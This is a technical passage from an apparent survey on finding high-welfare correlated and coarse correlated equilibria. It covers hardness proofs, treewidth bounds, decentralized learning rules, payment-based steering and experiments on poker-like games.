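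Every $\theta$ gives a point on the frontier, and a larger $\theta$ gives a smaller error, so a binary search over $\theta$ can find the best welfare for any target error above 0. For a target of 0.05 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the search starts at $\theta=0.5$ (error 0.1), then tries 0.75 (error 0.067) and 0.875 (error 0.04). It converges to $\theta=5/6$, where welfare is 0.7.

### Games with sparse interactions

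Each step of the search is a zero-sum game between a mediator and a deviator. In *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, both sides use follow the perturbed leader, a no-regret rule that adds random bonuses to past payoffs and plays the single choice with the highest total. Neither side has to store a distribution over exponentially many choices, and the mediator's average strategy is a list of $T$ joint actions. The mediator again chooses by maximising modified welfare, now with random bonuses.

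This is feasible if few players interact. Consider a graph with one point per player, where two players are connected if both can affect the payoff of the same player. A tree decomposition covers this graph with overlapping groups of players, arranged in a tree, so that every connected pair belongs to some group. The treewidth is the smallest possible size of the largest group, minus one. The solver works from the leaves to the root, recording the best total for each combination of actions within a group, and then recovers the joint action starting from the root.

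Suppose 100 players stand in a row, each with ten actions and a payoff that depends only on her own action and those of her immediate neighbours. Groups of three consecutive players cover every payoff, so the treewidth is 2. The 98 groups have 1,000 action combinations each, so the tables have 98,000 entries, compared with $10^{100}$ joint actions.

With $K$ groups and treewidth $k$, the error after $T$ rounds is of order $Kk\ln m/\sqrt T$, and the table in each round has $m^{k+1}$ entries per group. The guarantee is weak in practice, because with the stated constants and a step size of $1/\sqrt T$, reaching an error of 0.01 for the row of 100 players takes about $1.2\times10^{11}$ rounds.

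The method also fails if one player's payoff depends on everyone, because all players are then connected and the treewidth is $n-1$. The game with 100 drivers and ten roads is of this kind, so it needs the road-by-road search that uses its symmetry.

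## Hardness proofs: when high welfare cannot be computed

To reach the best welfare, the solvers in the last two sections repeatedly search for a joint action with high modified welfare, which they can do quickly only in games with a helpful structure. For succinct games in general, no polynomial-time method can reach the best welfare unless the widely held conjecture P ≠ NP is false. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as seating guests so that no two enemies share a table. The conjecture is that some of these problems cannot be solved in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, so if the conjecture is true, no NP-hard problem has such an algorithm.

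### Payoff tables and short descriptions

For a game given as a full payoff table, the linear program finds the best correlated equilibrium (CE) in time polynomial in the size of the table. With two players and 1,000 actions each, the table has two million payoffs and the program has a million variables. For a succinct game, an efficient algorithm must instead run in time polynomial in the size of the short description.

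Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best CE is NP-hard in eight classes of succinct games, including polymatrix games, scheduling games and congestion games. (They credit the polymatrix case to von Stengel.)

Their proof for congestion games starts from an NP-hard problem called exact cover. Given $3h$ items and $r$ sets of three items, the problem is to decide whether some $h$ of the sets together contain every item exactly once. They turn this into a game with one driver per set, one road per item and a bypass. Each driver takes either the three roads for the items in her set or the bypass. An item road delays a driver by 1 if she is alone on it and by 2 if she shares it. The bypass delays each driver on it by 3 if at most $r-h$ drivers take it, and by 4 otherwise.

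No driver can have a delay below 3. All drivers have a delay of 3 only if no two share an item road and at most $r-h$ use the bypass. At least $h$ drivers then use item roads, and their sets do not overlap, so they cover all $3h$ items exactly once. Conversely, an exact cover gives every driver a delay of 3, and this is an equilibrium because nobody can do better. The best CE therefore has a total delay of $3r$ if and only if the puzzle has a solution. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* extends the hardness result for all eight classes to coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

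### No guarantee above the worst equilibrium

Barman and Ligett proved that for succinct games in general, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more welfare than the worst CCE, unless P = NP. This result also covers algorithms that aim only for a fraction of the best equilibrium's welfare, such as 90 percent. They start from a succinct game in which it is NP-hard to decide whether any joint action has welfare of at least a target $V$, and they change it as follows.

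1. Every player gets one new action, which we call opting out.
2. If nobody opts out, each player receives $w(a)/n$, an equal share of the welfare in the old game. The old game thus becomes a game of common interest.
3. If exactly one player opts out, she receives $V/n$ and the others receive 0.
4. If several players opt out, each of them receives $\beta/n$ and the others receive 0. The number $\beta$ is at least $V/n$ and less than $V$.

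Opting out guarantees a player at least $\beta/n$ whatever the others do, so every CCE has welfare of at least $\beta$. If everybody opts out, welfare is exactly $\beta$ and nobody gains by returning to an old action, so this is the worst CCE.

If some CCE has welfare above $\beta$, it must sometimes choose a joint action of the old game, because welfare is at most $\beta$ whenever anyone opts out. A player who commits to opting out never loses when someone else opts out or when the mediator would have told her to opt out. The CCE condition therefore requires that she does not gain on average at the old joint actions, where opting out gives her $V/n$ and obeying gives her $w(a)/n$. The average of $w(a)$ over these joint actions is then at least $V$, so at least one of them reaches the target.

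Conversely, if some old joint action reaches the target, the best one is a Nash equilibrium of the new game, because switching to another old action cannot raise the shared payoff and opting out gives only $V/n$.

With 100 players, $V=80$ and $\beta=0.8$, either every CCE has welfare of exactly 0.8 or some CCE has welfare of at least 80. Deciding between these two cases is NP-hard.

In this example, gradient ascent and multiplicative weights both lead to the worst equilibrium. Suppose each player has two old actions and starts from the uniform strategy. The chance that none of the other 99 players opts out is $(2/3)^{99}$, or about $4\times10^{-18}$. Old actions therefore yield almost nothing, while opting out yields at least 0.008, so everyone moves towards opting out. Reweighting the past rounds does not help, because no recorded profile has welfare noticeably above 0.8. Adding a better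 joint action requires finding one first, which is the original NP-hard problem.

The proof also covers CEs, since both Nash equilibria it uses are CEs and every CE is a CCE. Barman and Ligett show that it is equally hard to raise the worst-off player's payoff above its level in the worst equilibrium, or to find a CCE that is Pareto-optimal among CCEs.

The hardness result also holds in potential games, where each player's gain from a deviation equals the change in one shared function. The new game has a potential of $w(a)/n$ if nobody opts out and $V/n+(k-1)\beta/n$ if $k$ players do. In the example, the potential is 1.592 when everyone opts out and at most 1 when nobody does. Maximizing the potential would therefore lead to the worst equilibrium.

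Even if a fast algorithm can find a joint action with a fixed fraction of the highest welfare, finding a CCE with higher welfare than the worst one can still be NP-hard. In the example, a joint action with welfare 79 is not an equilibrium, because each player receives 0.79 and could get 0.80 by opting out alone.

### When small gains are allowed

A player who opts out in that last case gains only 0.01, so the joint action with welfare 79 is a 0.01-approximate equilibrium. Barman and Ligett also prove that it is NP-hard to find a $1/(2n^3)$-approximate CCE whose welfare is at least $1+1/n$ times that of the worst CCE. For 100 players, the error is $5\times10^{-7}$, much smaller than 0.01, and the required welfare is only 1 percent above that of the worst CCE.

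The proof starts from a game in which it is NP-hard to find a joint action whose welfare is within 1 of the maximum, and builds the same new game with $V$ set to that maximum. Suppose an algorithm returns a distribution that meets both requirements.

- Joint actions in which someone opts out contribute at most $\beta$ to its welfare, so the old joint actions contribute at least $\beta/n\ge V/n^2$. None of them has welfare above $V$, so their total probability is at least $1/n^2$.
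- No player gains more than $1/(2n^3)$ by always opting out. Adding this up over the players and dividing by the probability of the old joint actions shows that their average welfare is at least $V-\tfrac12$.
- At least half the draws from the old joint actions are therefore within 1 of the highest welfare. About $2n^2$ draws from the whole distribution, or 20,000 for 100 players, find one on average.

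Because this last step uses random draws, the conclusion is slightly weaker than before. A polynomial-time algorithm for the task would give every problem in NP a randomized polynomial-time algorithm. Multiplicative weights reaches an error of $1/(2n^3)$ after $2n^6\ln m$ rounds, which is polynomial, but its welfare is not guaranteed to be above the worst.

More generally, for any $\delta$ between 1 and an inverse polynomial in $n$, the same hardness holds for a $\delta/(2n^2)$-approximate CCE with welfare more than $1+\delta$ times the worst. The theorem does not cover an error of 0.01 with 100 players. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* suggests that the best welfare may become easy to compute once the allowed error is large enough. That cannot hold exactly in every class of games, because at an error of 1 every distribution qualifies and the problem becomes plain welfare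 maximisation, which is NP-hard in many succinct games.

### Two players and few product profiles

The linear program solves two-player games quickly, but its solution may mix many product profiles, whereas players who learn for $T$ rounds produce a mixture of only $T$. *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* proves that even in two-player games, it is NP-hard to find a near-optimal CCE that mixes at most $m^{1-\delta}$ product profiles, for any constant $\delta>0$. Near-optimal means the equilibrium error and the welfare shortfall are both below $m^{-c}$ for some constant $c$. The shortfall is measured against the best CCE with the same number of profiles, which is an easier standard to meet than the best CCE overall.

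The proof starts from the maximum clique problem, which asks for the largest set of nodes in a graph that are all connected to each other. It extends a reduction that Gilboa and Zemel used for Nash equilibria in 1989. For a graph with $m$ nodes and a clique size $k$ to test, each player either claims a node or raids one.

- If both claim, each earns 1/2 when the two nodes are connected or the same, and 0 otherwise. If the nodes are the same, each also earns a tiny bonus $\gamma/2$.
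- If one player raids the node that the other has claimed, the raider earns $k/2$ and the other loses $k/2$.
- All other payoffs are 0.

If a player claims any node with probability much above $1/k$, the opponent can earn more than 1/2 by raiding that node. Each player must therefore spread her claims over about $k$ nodes. Welfare can exceed 1 only if the claimed nodes are almost always connected or the same. The bonus leads both players to claim the same nodes, so they cannot use two separate groups that are connected only to each other. A single profile with high enough welfare therefore reveals a clique.

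More profiles allow a larger bonus. Suppose that four nodes form a clique and $k=4$. If each player independently claims one of the four at random, they match with probability 1/4 and welfare is $1+\gamma/4$. If a coin flip first selects one of two pairs, and each player then independently claims a node at random within it, they match with probability 1/2 and welfare is $1+\gamma/2$. Each player still claims each node a quarter of the time, so a player who commits in advance to raiding one node earns $2\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, less than she earns by obeying. This second mixture is a CCE but not a CE, because a player who knows her recommended node can raid it and earn 1 on average.

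In general, $T$ profiles can reach a welfare of $1+\gamma T/k$ if the graph has a clique of size $k$ and $T$ divides $k$. A CCE with welfare close enough to this must contain a profile whose claims are spread over a clique of at least $k/T$ nodes. Trying different values of $k$ then finds a clique within a factor $2T$ of the largest. Zuckerman proved in 2007 that finding a clique within a factor $m^{1-\delta}$ of the largest is NP-hard, which gives the bound on $T$.

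The result is consistent with the linear program. Suppose the mediator picks a node uniformly at random and tells both players to claim it. Each earns $(1+\gamma)/2$, and neither can earn more by switching to a fixed claim or raid. This is the best CCE for every graph, so finding it gives no information about cliques. It mixes $m$ product profiles, one for each node. Since $m$ profiles are always enough in a two-player game, the problem is easy at $T=m$ and hard at $T=m^{1-\delta}$.

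The limit applies even if the players know the whole game, coordinate in advance, take turns updating or give unequal weights to the rounds. It therefore also applies to a second optimisation that only reweights the recorded profiles. Each joint action that a solver adds counts as another profile, so the solver can avoid the limit only by mixing nearly $m$ profiles or more. No comparable limit is known for CCE without a welfare requirement, but *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (2026) bounds how many joint actions an approximate CE needs.

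The proof requires very high precision. For $k=10$ and $T=2$, $\gamma$ must be below about $5\times10^{-12}$, and the welfare may fall short by at most about $3\times10^{-23}$. A second theorem in *Barriers to Welfare Maximization with No-Regret Learning* covers much larger errors but relies on a different assumption, the planted clique conjecture. Take a random graph on $m$ nodes in which each pair is connected with probability 1/2, and hide a clique in it by connecting $k$ chosen nodes. The largest clique that arises by chance has about $2\log_2m$ nodes, so a larger hidden clique can in principle be identified. Searching for it takes about $m^{\log m}$ steps, and the conjecture is that no method is much faster when $k$ is a power of $\log m$.

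In a random graph with a million nodes, cliques of up to about 40 nodes occur by chance, and polynomial-time methods can find hidden cliques of around 1,000 nodes or more. No polynomial-time method is known for hidden cliques of sizes in between. *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026) lists several restricted kinds of algorithm that provably fail at these sizes, which supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

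If the conjecture holds, finding a near-optimal mixture of a constant number of profiles with some constant error takes $m^{\Omega(\log m)}$ time, which is more than any polynomial. The same bound holds when the number of profiles is a power of $\log m$ and the errors are $1/(\log m)^c$. In both cases, the permitted errors depend on the number of profiles. Proving NP-hardness is not a realistic goal here, because algorithms already find approximate Nash equilibria at this precision in about $m^{\log m}$ time.

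### The treewidth lower bound

With many players and sparse interactions, the solver in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* needs a table of $m^{k+1}$ entries for each group of players, where $m$ is the number of actions per player and $k$ is the treewidth. If 100 players are arranged in a ten-by-ten grid and only neighbours affect each other's payoffs, the treewidth is 10. Each group's table then has 177,147 entries with three actions per player, and $10^{11}$ with ten.

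The paper proves that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can replace the base $m$ with a smaller number. Its theorem concerns a broader task, in which groups of players may deviate together and the mediator minimises the largest average gain of any group. The proof uses graph colouring. Each node becomes a player who chooses one of $q$ colours and always earns 0. Each edge becomes a player with a single action, who earns 1 if the colours at its two ends differ. Each group that may deviate consists of an edge and its two end nodes. Every edge has different colours at its ends if and only if no group can gain.

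The same game gives a lower bound for welfare. No player can gain by deviating, because the node players always earn 0 and the edge players have only one action. Every distribution is therefore a CE, and the best CE has welfare equal to the number of edges if and only if $q$ colours are enough. A CE with welfare within 1/3 of that number also solves the colouring problem, because a faulty colouring loses at least 1, so a random draw from the CE is a correct colouring with probability at least 2/3.

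The proof assumes the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH). In the paper's version, for any $\zeta>0$, no algorithm running in time $(2-\zeta)^v$, up to polynomial factors, can decide whether a logical formula with $v$ variables is satisfiable. Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh had shown that if SETH holds, deciding whether a graph of treewidth $k$ can be coloured with $q$ colours takes at least about $q^k$ steps.

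In October 2026, algorithms by OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a weaker hypothesis, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which concerns formulas made of clauses with three literals. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time for clauses of any fixed length as

$$2^{O(v\log\log v/\sqrt{\log v})}.$$

The form of SETH that limits clause length is therefore false too. The treewidth bound relies on a form without this limit, which Brunner and colleagues note is still open. The new algorithms have little practical effect so far. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type gain nothing on general three-literal formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables.

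If the remaining form of SETH also fails, a weaker bound would still hold under the satisfiability hypothesis of 1990, which Brunner and colleagues propose relying on. This hypothesis states that no algorithm decides formulas of length $L$ in time $2^{L^{1-\zeta}}$ for any constant $\zeta>0$. It implies that graphs of treewidth $k$ cannot be coloured in time $2^{O(k^{1-\zeta})}$, up to polynomial factors. Through the colouring game, the same limit holds for finding the best CE, even with three actions per player. The time would still have to grow almost exponentially with the treewidth, but the base might be smaller than $m$. *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* (2026) keeps exact bases for a broad class of constraint problems by assuming tw-SETH, a version of SETH stated in terms of treewidth.

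None of this affects the NP-hardness proofs, which rely only on P ≠ NP or, for approximate equilibria, on the assumption that randomized algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time.

### Which games escape

Anonymous games avoid this hardness because a player's payoff depends only on her own action and on how many others chose each action. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give each player a separate variable for each such combination, so a game with 100 players and two actions needs 20,000 variables instead of $2^{100}$.

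But the players' variables must all describe the same joint play. With two players, one player's variables might have player 1 always choosing the first action and player 2 the second, while the other's have the reverse. Each set is a valid distribution, but no joint distribution fits both. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden add one variable for each possible division of the players among the actions, 101 here, and equations that tie all the players' variables to these new ones. The mediator can then draw a division and then an assignment of players to actions. Polymatrix and congestion games have no such short summary of the joint play, because a player in them can face exponentially many different payoffs.

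| Game | What keeps the problem small | What a solver can find in polynomial time |
|---|---|---|
| Full payoff table | The input lists every joint action | Best CE |
| Anonymous | Only the numbers on each action matter | Best CE |
| Graphical, small treewidth | Small overlapping groups cover all payoffs | Best CE |
| Aggregative | A total with few entries links the players | Approximate CE with nearly the best welfare |
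| Succinct in general | Nothing | Some CE in most known classes, with no welfare guarantee above the worst |

The hardness theorems are consistent with the positive theorems because Barman and Ligett's algorithm is efficient only if high modified welfare can be found efficiently. Their theorem on approximate equilibria implies that this search is intractable in general succinct games, even approximately. Modified welfare can be negative, so methods that guarantee a fixed fraction of the maximum do not carry over to it.

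The welfare guarantees for learning rules are also consistent with the hardness results. A smoothness bound cannot guarantee more welfare than the worst CCE has, which in the opting-out example with a solution is at most 1 percent of the highest welfare. The factor 5/2 for routing games with linear delays also bounds the worst CCE, so learners reach it without searching for a good one. The opting-out construction does not rule out doing better in those games, because adding the new action generally takes a game out of its class. For congestion games themselves, the exact-cover proof shows only that computing the exact optimum is hard.

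## Proofs for players who learn on their own: experimentation rules and payments

Players who learn on their own know much less than a central solver, and gradient ascent or multiplicative weights can leave them with poor welfare. Researchers have tried to improve welfare with a learning rule that keeps players experimenting until their payoffs are good, and with payments that change the players' incentives.

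### Content and discontent players

A learning rule is completely uncoupled if each player uses only her own past actions and payoffs. One example is Young's *trial-and-error learning*. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013) states that if the game has a pure Nash equilibrium and players using this rule experiment rarely enough, they spend nearly all rounds in pure equilibria. A variant by Pradelski and Young, in *Learning efficient Nash equilibria in distributed systems*, selects the pure equilibrium with the highest welfare.

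Marden, Young and Pao (2011), in *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning*, dropped the equilibrium requirement and aimed for the joint action with the highest welfare. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, restate the 2011 rule. In this version, payoffs lie between 0 and 1, $\xi$ is a small positive number, and $c$ is at least the number of players.

- A content player repeats her usual action, except that with probability $\xi^c$ she tries another. She stays content as long as her action and payoff are the usual ones.
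- If either changes, she accepts the new action and payoff $u$ as her usual ones with probability $\xi^{1-u}$. Otherwise she becomes discontent.
- A discontent player picks an action at random and becomes content with it with probability $\xi^{1-u}$.

Multiplying the acceptance probabilities adds the payoffs in the exponent, so discontent players settle on a joint action $a$ with probability of order $\xi^{n-w(a)}$. Once all players are content, only a rare experiment can unsettle them, and the chance of this is about the same at every joint action. As $\xi$ shrinks, the players therefore spend nearly all their time at joint actions with the highest welfare. The proof requires an interdependent game, in which every group of players can affect the payoff of someone outside it, so that one player's discontent can spread to everyone.

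Convergence can be extremely slow. If the payoffs of Chicken are divided by 10, (yield, yield) has welfare 1.2 and each pure equilibrium has welfare 0.9. The drivers are then about $\xi^{-0.3}$ times as likely to settle on (yield, yield) as on either pure equilibrium, or only about 4 times as likely when $\xi=0.01$. For the drivers to play (yield, yield) in 99 percent of rounds, $\xi$ must be about $2\times10^{-8}$. At that $\xi$, with $c=2$, drivers who settle on (yield, dare) stay there for about $10^{15}$ rounds.

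### Reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium

In Chicken, this rule leads to (yield, yield), which is not an equilibrium. *Selecting efficient correlated equilibria through distributed learning* (Marden, 2017) gives a completely uncoupled rule that respects incentives. In any finite game with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without special coincidences, the frequencies of play match a welfare-maximising coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) a very high proportion of the time. A variant does the same for correlated equilibrium (CE).

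As Borowski, Marden and Shamma (2015) point out in *Learning Efficient Correlated Equilibria*, players without a shared signal can correlate their actions by moving through a fixed cycle in step. In Chicken, the cycle (yield, yield), (yield, dare), (yield, yield), (dare, yield) plays each pair of actions as often as the best CE does, so welfare is 10.5. But a driver who noticed the cycle could predict when the other would yield, and dare then.

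Borowski and her co-authors replace the cycle with a random number between 0 and 1 that every player sees in each round. A strategy divides this range into at most $\Omega$ equal parts and assigns an action to each. With four parts, driver 1 can play yield, yield, yield, dare while driver 2 plays yield, yield, dare, yield, which gives the best correlated equilibrium. With at most three parts, they can do no better than Aumann's even split, which has welfare 10.

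Each period has three phases. Players first measure the payoff of their usual strategies. In the second phase, a content player occasionally tries a fixed action and keeps it only if its payoff is noticeably higher. In the third phase, players whose payoffs have fallen become discontent. At a CCE, no player can gain by switching to a fixed action, so the experimenter returns to her old strategy, and disrupting play requires an event with probability of order $\xi^{2c}$. If play is not a CCE, a single experiment, with probability of order $\xi^c$, can end it. CCEs therefore last much longer than other joint strategies, and the acceptance probabilities $\xi^{1-u}$ favour the CCE with the highest welfare.

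Borowski and colleagues prove that for any probability $p < 1$, if $\xi$ is small enough, then at all sufficiently late times the players are, with probability at least $p$, using the best CCE that their strategies can express. If their strategies can express no CCE, the players maximise welfare without that constraint. The abstract of the 2019 journal version, *Learning to Play Efficient Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, states the same result. The equilibrium is stable partly because players test only fixed actions. A driver who could choose her action based on the public number would gain by daring whenever it indicated (yield, yield).

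Neither theorem bounds the time by a polynomial in the size of the game. In the proof by Borowski and colleagues, each phase lasts $1/\xi^{nc+1}$ rounds with $c>n$. For two drivers and $\xi=0.01$, that is more than $10^{10}$ rounds, and for 100 players the exponent is above 10,000. Under the usual complexity assumptions, the hardness results rule out a polynomial bound for all succinct games, because a computer could simulate the players.

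### Rules with one-bit messages

Some newer rules let players exchange a little information. In Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, each player broadcasts one bit after trying a random strategy. She sends 0 if another strategy would have raised her payoff by more than her tolerance. Otherwise she sends 1 with a probability that is again $\xi^{1-u}$ when payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and welfare is their sum.

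All players send 1 only at a pure approximate Nash equilibrium $a$, where they do so with probability $\xi^{n-w(a)}$. They therefore all send 1 most often at the equilibrium with the highest welfare. After the exploration stage, each player commits to the strategy that she played most often when everyone sent 1. The expected total shortfall from the best such equilibrium grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, apart from errors due to exploration.

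These rules target a single pure joint strategy, so they cannot produce the best CE of Chicken. Drivers who tolerate no loss reach welfare 9, while drivers who each tolerate a loss of 1 in the original payoff units can settle on (yield, yield). The logarithm also hides the dependence on the number of players. With 100 players and two actions each, random exploration hits any given joint action about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

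This version assumes that every bit reaches every player. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) allows links between neighbours to change and fail. Players pass on time-stamped tables of everyone's recent bits and decide by majority whether all players were content in an earlier phase. The logarithmic bound still holds, again with an error from exploration.

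### One player who breaks the rule

Every rule so far assumes that all players follow it. Shah and Marden show that if one player acts at random while the others follow the 2011 rule, then in the long run the others are all discontent and every joint action is equally frequent.

A selfish player can also exploit the others. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma might pay each player 0.5 for mutual cooperation and 0.2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0.8 and the other player gets 0. Player 1 follows the common rule but feeds it false payoffs, replacing 0.5 with 0.02, 0.8 with 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.01. Her false payoff and Player 2's true payoff then sum to 0.52 at mutual cooperation and to 0.9 where only she defects. The rule therefore leads to the outcome where only she defects, and she earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. Player 2 cannot detect this because he sees only his own payoffs. The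 same argument applies to every completely uncoupled rule that always finds the joint action with the highest welfare.

Players can also manipulate rules designed to reach a CCE. In Chicken, a driver who always dares teaches the other to always yield, and earns 7 instead of 5.25. Under the one-bit rule, a player can decide which equilibrium the group selects by sending 0 at every equilibrium except her favourite.

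### Steering by payments

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, assume only that the players have low regret. A mediator knows the game and a bound on the regret, observes play, and can pay the players but not fine them. Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and that the target is a pure Nash equilibrium. In each round the mediator pays a player

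- a small bonus $\alpha$ if she plays her target action, and
- a further 1 if she plays it and someone else does not play theirs.

Her target action then gives her a payoff at least $\alpha$ higher than any other action, whatever the others do. If the others play their target actions, hers is already a best reply, and if they don't, the extra payment covers anything she could gain by switching.

Let $r$ be the largest average regret among the players, counting the payments. A player loses at least $\alpha$ in each round she is off target, so she is off target in at most a fraction $r/\alpha$ of the rounds. Compensation is due only when someone else is off target, so the average payment to a player is at most $\alpha+nr/\alpha$. With $\alpha=\sqrt{nr}$ this is $2\sqrt{nr}$, which falls as $T^{-1/4}$ if $r$ falls as $T^{-1/2}$. For two players with two actions who use multiplicative weights,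 the bound on the average payment falls to 0.01 after about 9 billion rounds.

Although the average payment vanishes, Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget $K$ is enough for all low-regret players. Suppose two players can coordinate on a good or a bad equilibrium, and the mediator wants the good one. Suppose also that the players play the bad equilibrium whenever the mediator's offers leave it an equilibrium, and otherwise play a joint action that earns them more than 1/2 in payments. They can do the latter at most $2K$ times before the budget runs out, so it adds only a bounded amount to their regret, while their permitted regret grows as $\sqrt T$. They are therefore low-regret players, yet they play the bad equilibrium in all but finitely many rounds.

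Some learners can be cheaper to steer. In Chicken, gradient ascent magnifies the initial difference in how likely the drivers are to yield, so a mediator can pay the less likely driver for yielding and stop once that driver becomes the more likely one to yield.

Payments alone cannot steer players to every mixed equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if their actions match and −1 if they differ, and a third player loses 10 when they match. In the best Nash equilibrium, the first two players randomise evenly. But low-regret players can match in every round, and the mediator can prevent this only with payments whose average per round does not shrink to zero.

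The mediator can overcome this by also privately recommending actions drawn from a CE. Obeying every recommendation is then a pure Nash equilibrium of the larger game that includes the recommendations, and the mediator can steer players to it with similar payments. For a game given by a payoff table, compensation of 2 instead of 1 is enough. The larger amount is needed because other players may disobey mainly in the cases where obeying would have raised a player's payoff. In Chicken, play can approach the best CE this way, so welfare approaches $w^*=10.5$.

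The method extends to games played on a tree, but if the mediator sees only the moves that players actually make, it can fail under any constant limit on the payment per round. The payment that breaks a bad equilibrium may have to be offered on a rarely reached branch, where it must be large to affect players' incentives. With payments that grow with $T$, the average payment falls only as $T^{-1/8}$.

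The mediator also needs a target equilibrium. It can compute the best one first, or optimise while it steers, which gives a rate of $T^{-1/6}$ in games with a payoff table. Two later papers drop the assumption that the mediator knows the players' payoffs. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), it learns them from how the players respond to payments. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) combines learning, computing and steering, and proves that the average payment and the shortfall from the best equilibrium both tend to zero.

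### Payments between the players

Steering uses money from outside the game. In Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, the players pay each other instead, which leaves their total payoff unchanged. Player $p$ promises player $q$ an amount that $q$ receives only if $q$ keeps to an agreed strategy. A *self-enforcing transfer equilibrium* consists of agreed strategies, which the players play independently, and promises that meet two conditions.

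1. No player gains by leaving her agreed strategy, counting the payments that she would forfeit.
2. No player promises any group of others more than she would lose if that group switched to whatever is worst for her.

In Chicken, a driver who dares against one who yields gains 1 and lowers the other driver's payoff by 4. Promised payments between 1 and 4 therefore sustain (yield, yield). If both drivers promise 2, the payments cancel and each keeps 6. Welfare is then 12, above the $w^*$ of 10.5 without payments.

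The main theorem concerns polymatrix games, which consist of two-player games between neighbours. Its agreed strategies can be any stationary point of welfare, a product profile $x$ at which no player can raise total welfare by changing only her own strategy. Let each player promise every other player $q$ the most that $q$ could cost her by deviating. If $q$ complies, she receives

$$u_q(x)+\sum_{p\ne q}\Bigl[u_p(x)-\min_j u_p(j,x_{-q})\Bigr]=w(x)-\sum_{p\ne q}\min_j u_p(j,x_{-q}).$$

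If she switches to action $i$, she receives only $u_q(i,x_{-q})$, which equals $w(i,x_{-q})$ minus what the others then earn. The others earn at least the minima in the formula. Since $w(x)\ge w(i,x_{-q})$ at a stationary point, she does at least as well by complying.

Projected gradient ascent finds such points if each player follows the gradient of welfare instead of her own payoff. In Chicken, welfare is $9y_1+9y_2-6y_1y_2$ when the drivers yield with probabilities $y_1$ and $y_2$. Welfare always rises when either driver yields more, so every starting point leads to (yield, yield). In general, with a suitable step size, some step among the first $T$ has an error of at most $6n\sqrt{m/T}$. For two players with ten actions each, this bound guarantees an error of at most 0.01 within 14.4 million steps.

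A stationary point can still have low welfare. If two players earn 1 each when both choose A, 0.1 each when both choose B, and nothing otherwise, then both choosing B is a stationary point with welfare 0.2, although $w^*=2$. Finding the highest welfare in polymatrix games is NP-hard.

The players can also learn without a central solver. After each round, a player pays each neighbour the payoff she got from their shared game, minus the lowest payoff the neighbour's choice could have given her. The neighbour's own gradient then points towards higher total welfare. The error after $T$ rounds falls as $T^{-1/6}$, so halving it takes 64 times as many rounds.

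The two conditions cover broken promises and broken agreements separately. A player might gain by withdrawing her promises and also changing her action, and Liu and colleagues give a two-player game in which no payment plan makes the best profile safe against this. They propose a mediator with legal power who makes binding offers, so that each player must accept both the payments and the prescribed strategy or decline both. This can sustain the highest welfare in any finite game, but it relies on the other players punishing anyone who declines, even if doing so is not in their own interest.

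| Approach | Information | Enforcement | Welfare target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content and discontent rules for CCE | Own actions and payoffs, plus a public random number in one version | Everyone must follow the rule | Best CCE |
| One-bit messages | Own payoffs and everyone's bits | Everyone must follow the rule and signal honestly | Best pure approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Steering | The mediator sees play and knows the payoffs or learns them | The mediator must pay as promised, with outside money | $w^*$, if the mediator can compute the target |
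| Self-enforcing transfers | Own payoffs and neighbours' actions, for the learning rule | Payments must depend on compliance, for example through escrow | Stationary point of welfare in polymatrix games |
| Binding offers | The mediator knows a good profile and what each player would accept | Legal enforcement of payments and actions | Highest welfare of any joint action |

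## Tests: computer experiments, laboratory play and market data

The theorems bound errors and welfare in the worst game, and they assume that players follow a set rule or at least keep their regret low. Tests can show how particular games compare with the worst case, and whether people behave as the theorems assume. A high welfare score is informative only if the game has a low-welfare equilibrium that the players could have reached, because every algorithm scores well when all the equilibria have nearly the same welfare.

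### Learners in card games

In *Learning to Correlate in Multi-Player General-Sum Sequential Games*, Celli, Marchesi and colleagues (2019) tested learning rules on games played on a tree. The games were three-player versions of Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em (two simplified poker games), Goofspiel (in which players bid cards for prizes), and randomly generated games. Because even the smallest poker game has more than $10^{20}$ joint plans, they ran regret matching separately at each decision point and rebuilt a compact form of the joint strategy in every round. The average of these joint strategies approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

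The main baseline, column generation, ran only until it found any CCE. In Kuhn poker with six card ranks, this took 3 hours 47 minutes, while the learners reduced their error to 0.05 percent of the payoff range in 11 minutes. With ten ranks, the learners needed about four hours to reach the same error, and column generation had not found a CCE after 24 hours.

Small errors took a long time to reach in larger games. In Leduc hold'em with eight ranks, reaching an error of 5 percent took 20 minutes, and 0.5 percent took more than a day. Under the worst-case bound, a tenfold cut in the error takes 100 times as many rounds. In the random games of depth 12, the first tenfold cut multiplied the running time by about 12, and the second by about 7. In ten-rank Kuhn poker the factors were 10 and 207. Running time is only a rough measure of the number of rounds, but the random games look much easier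 than the worst case, while Kuhn poker does not.

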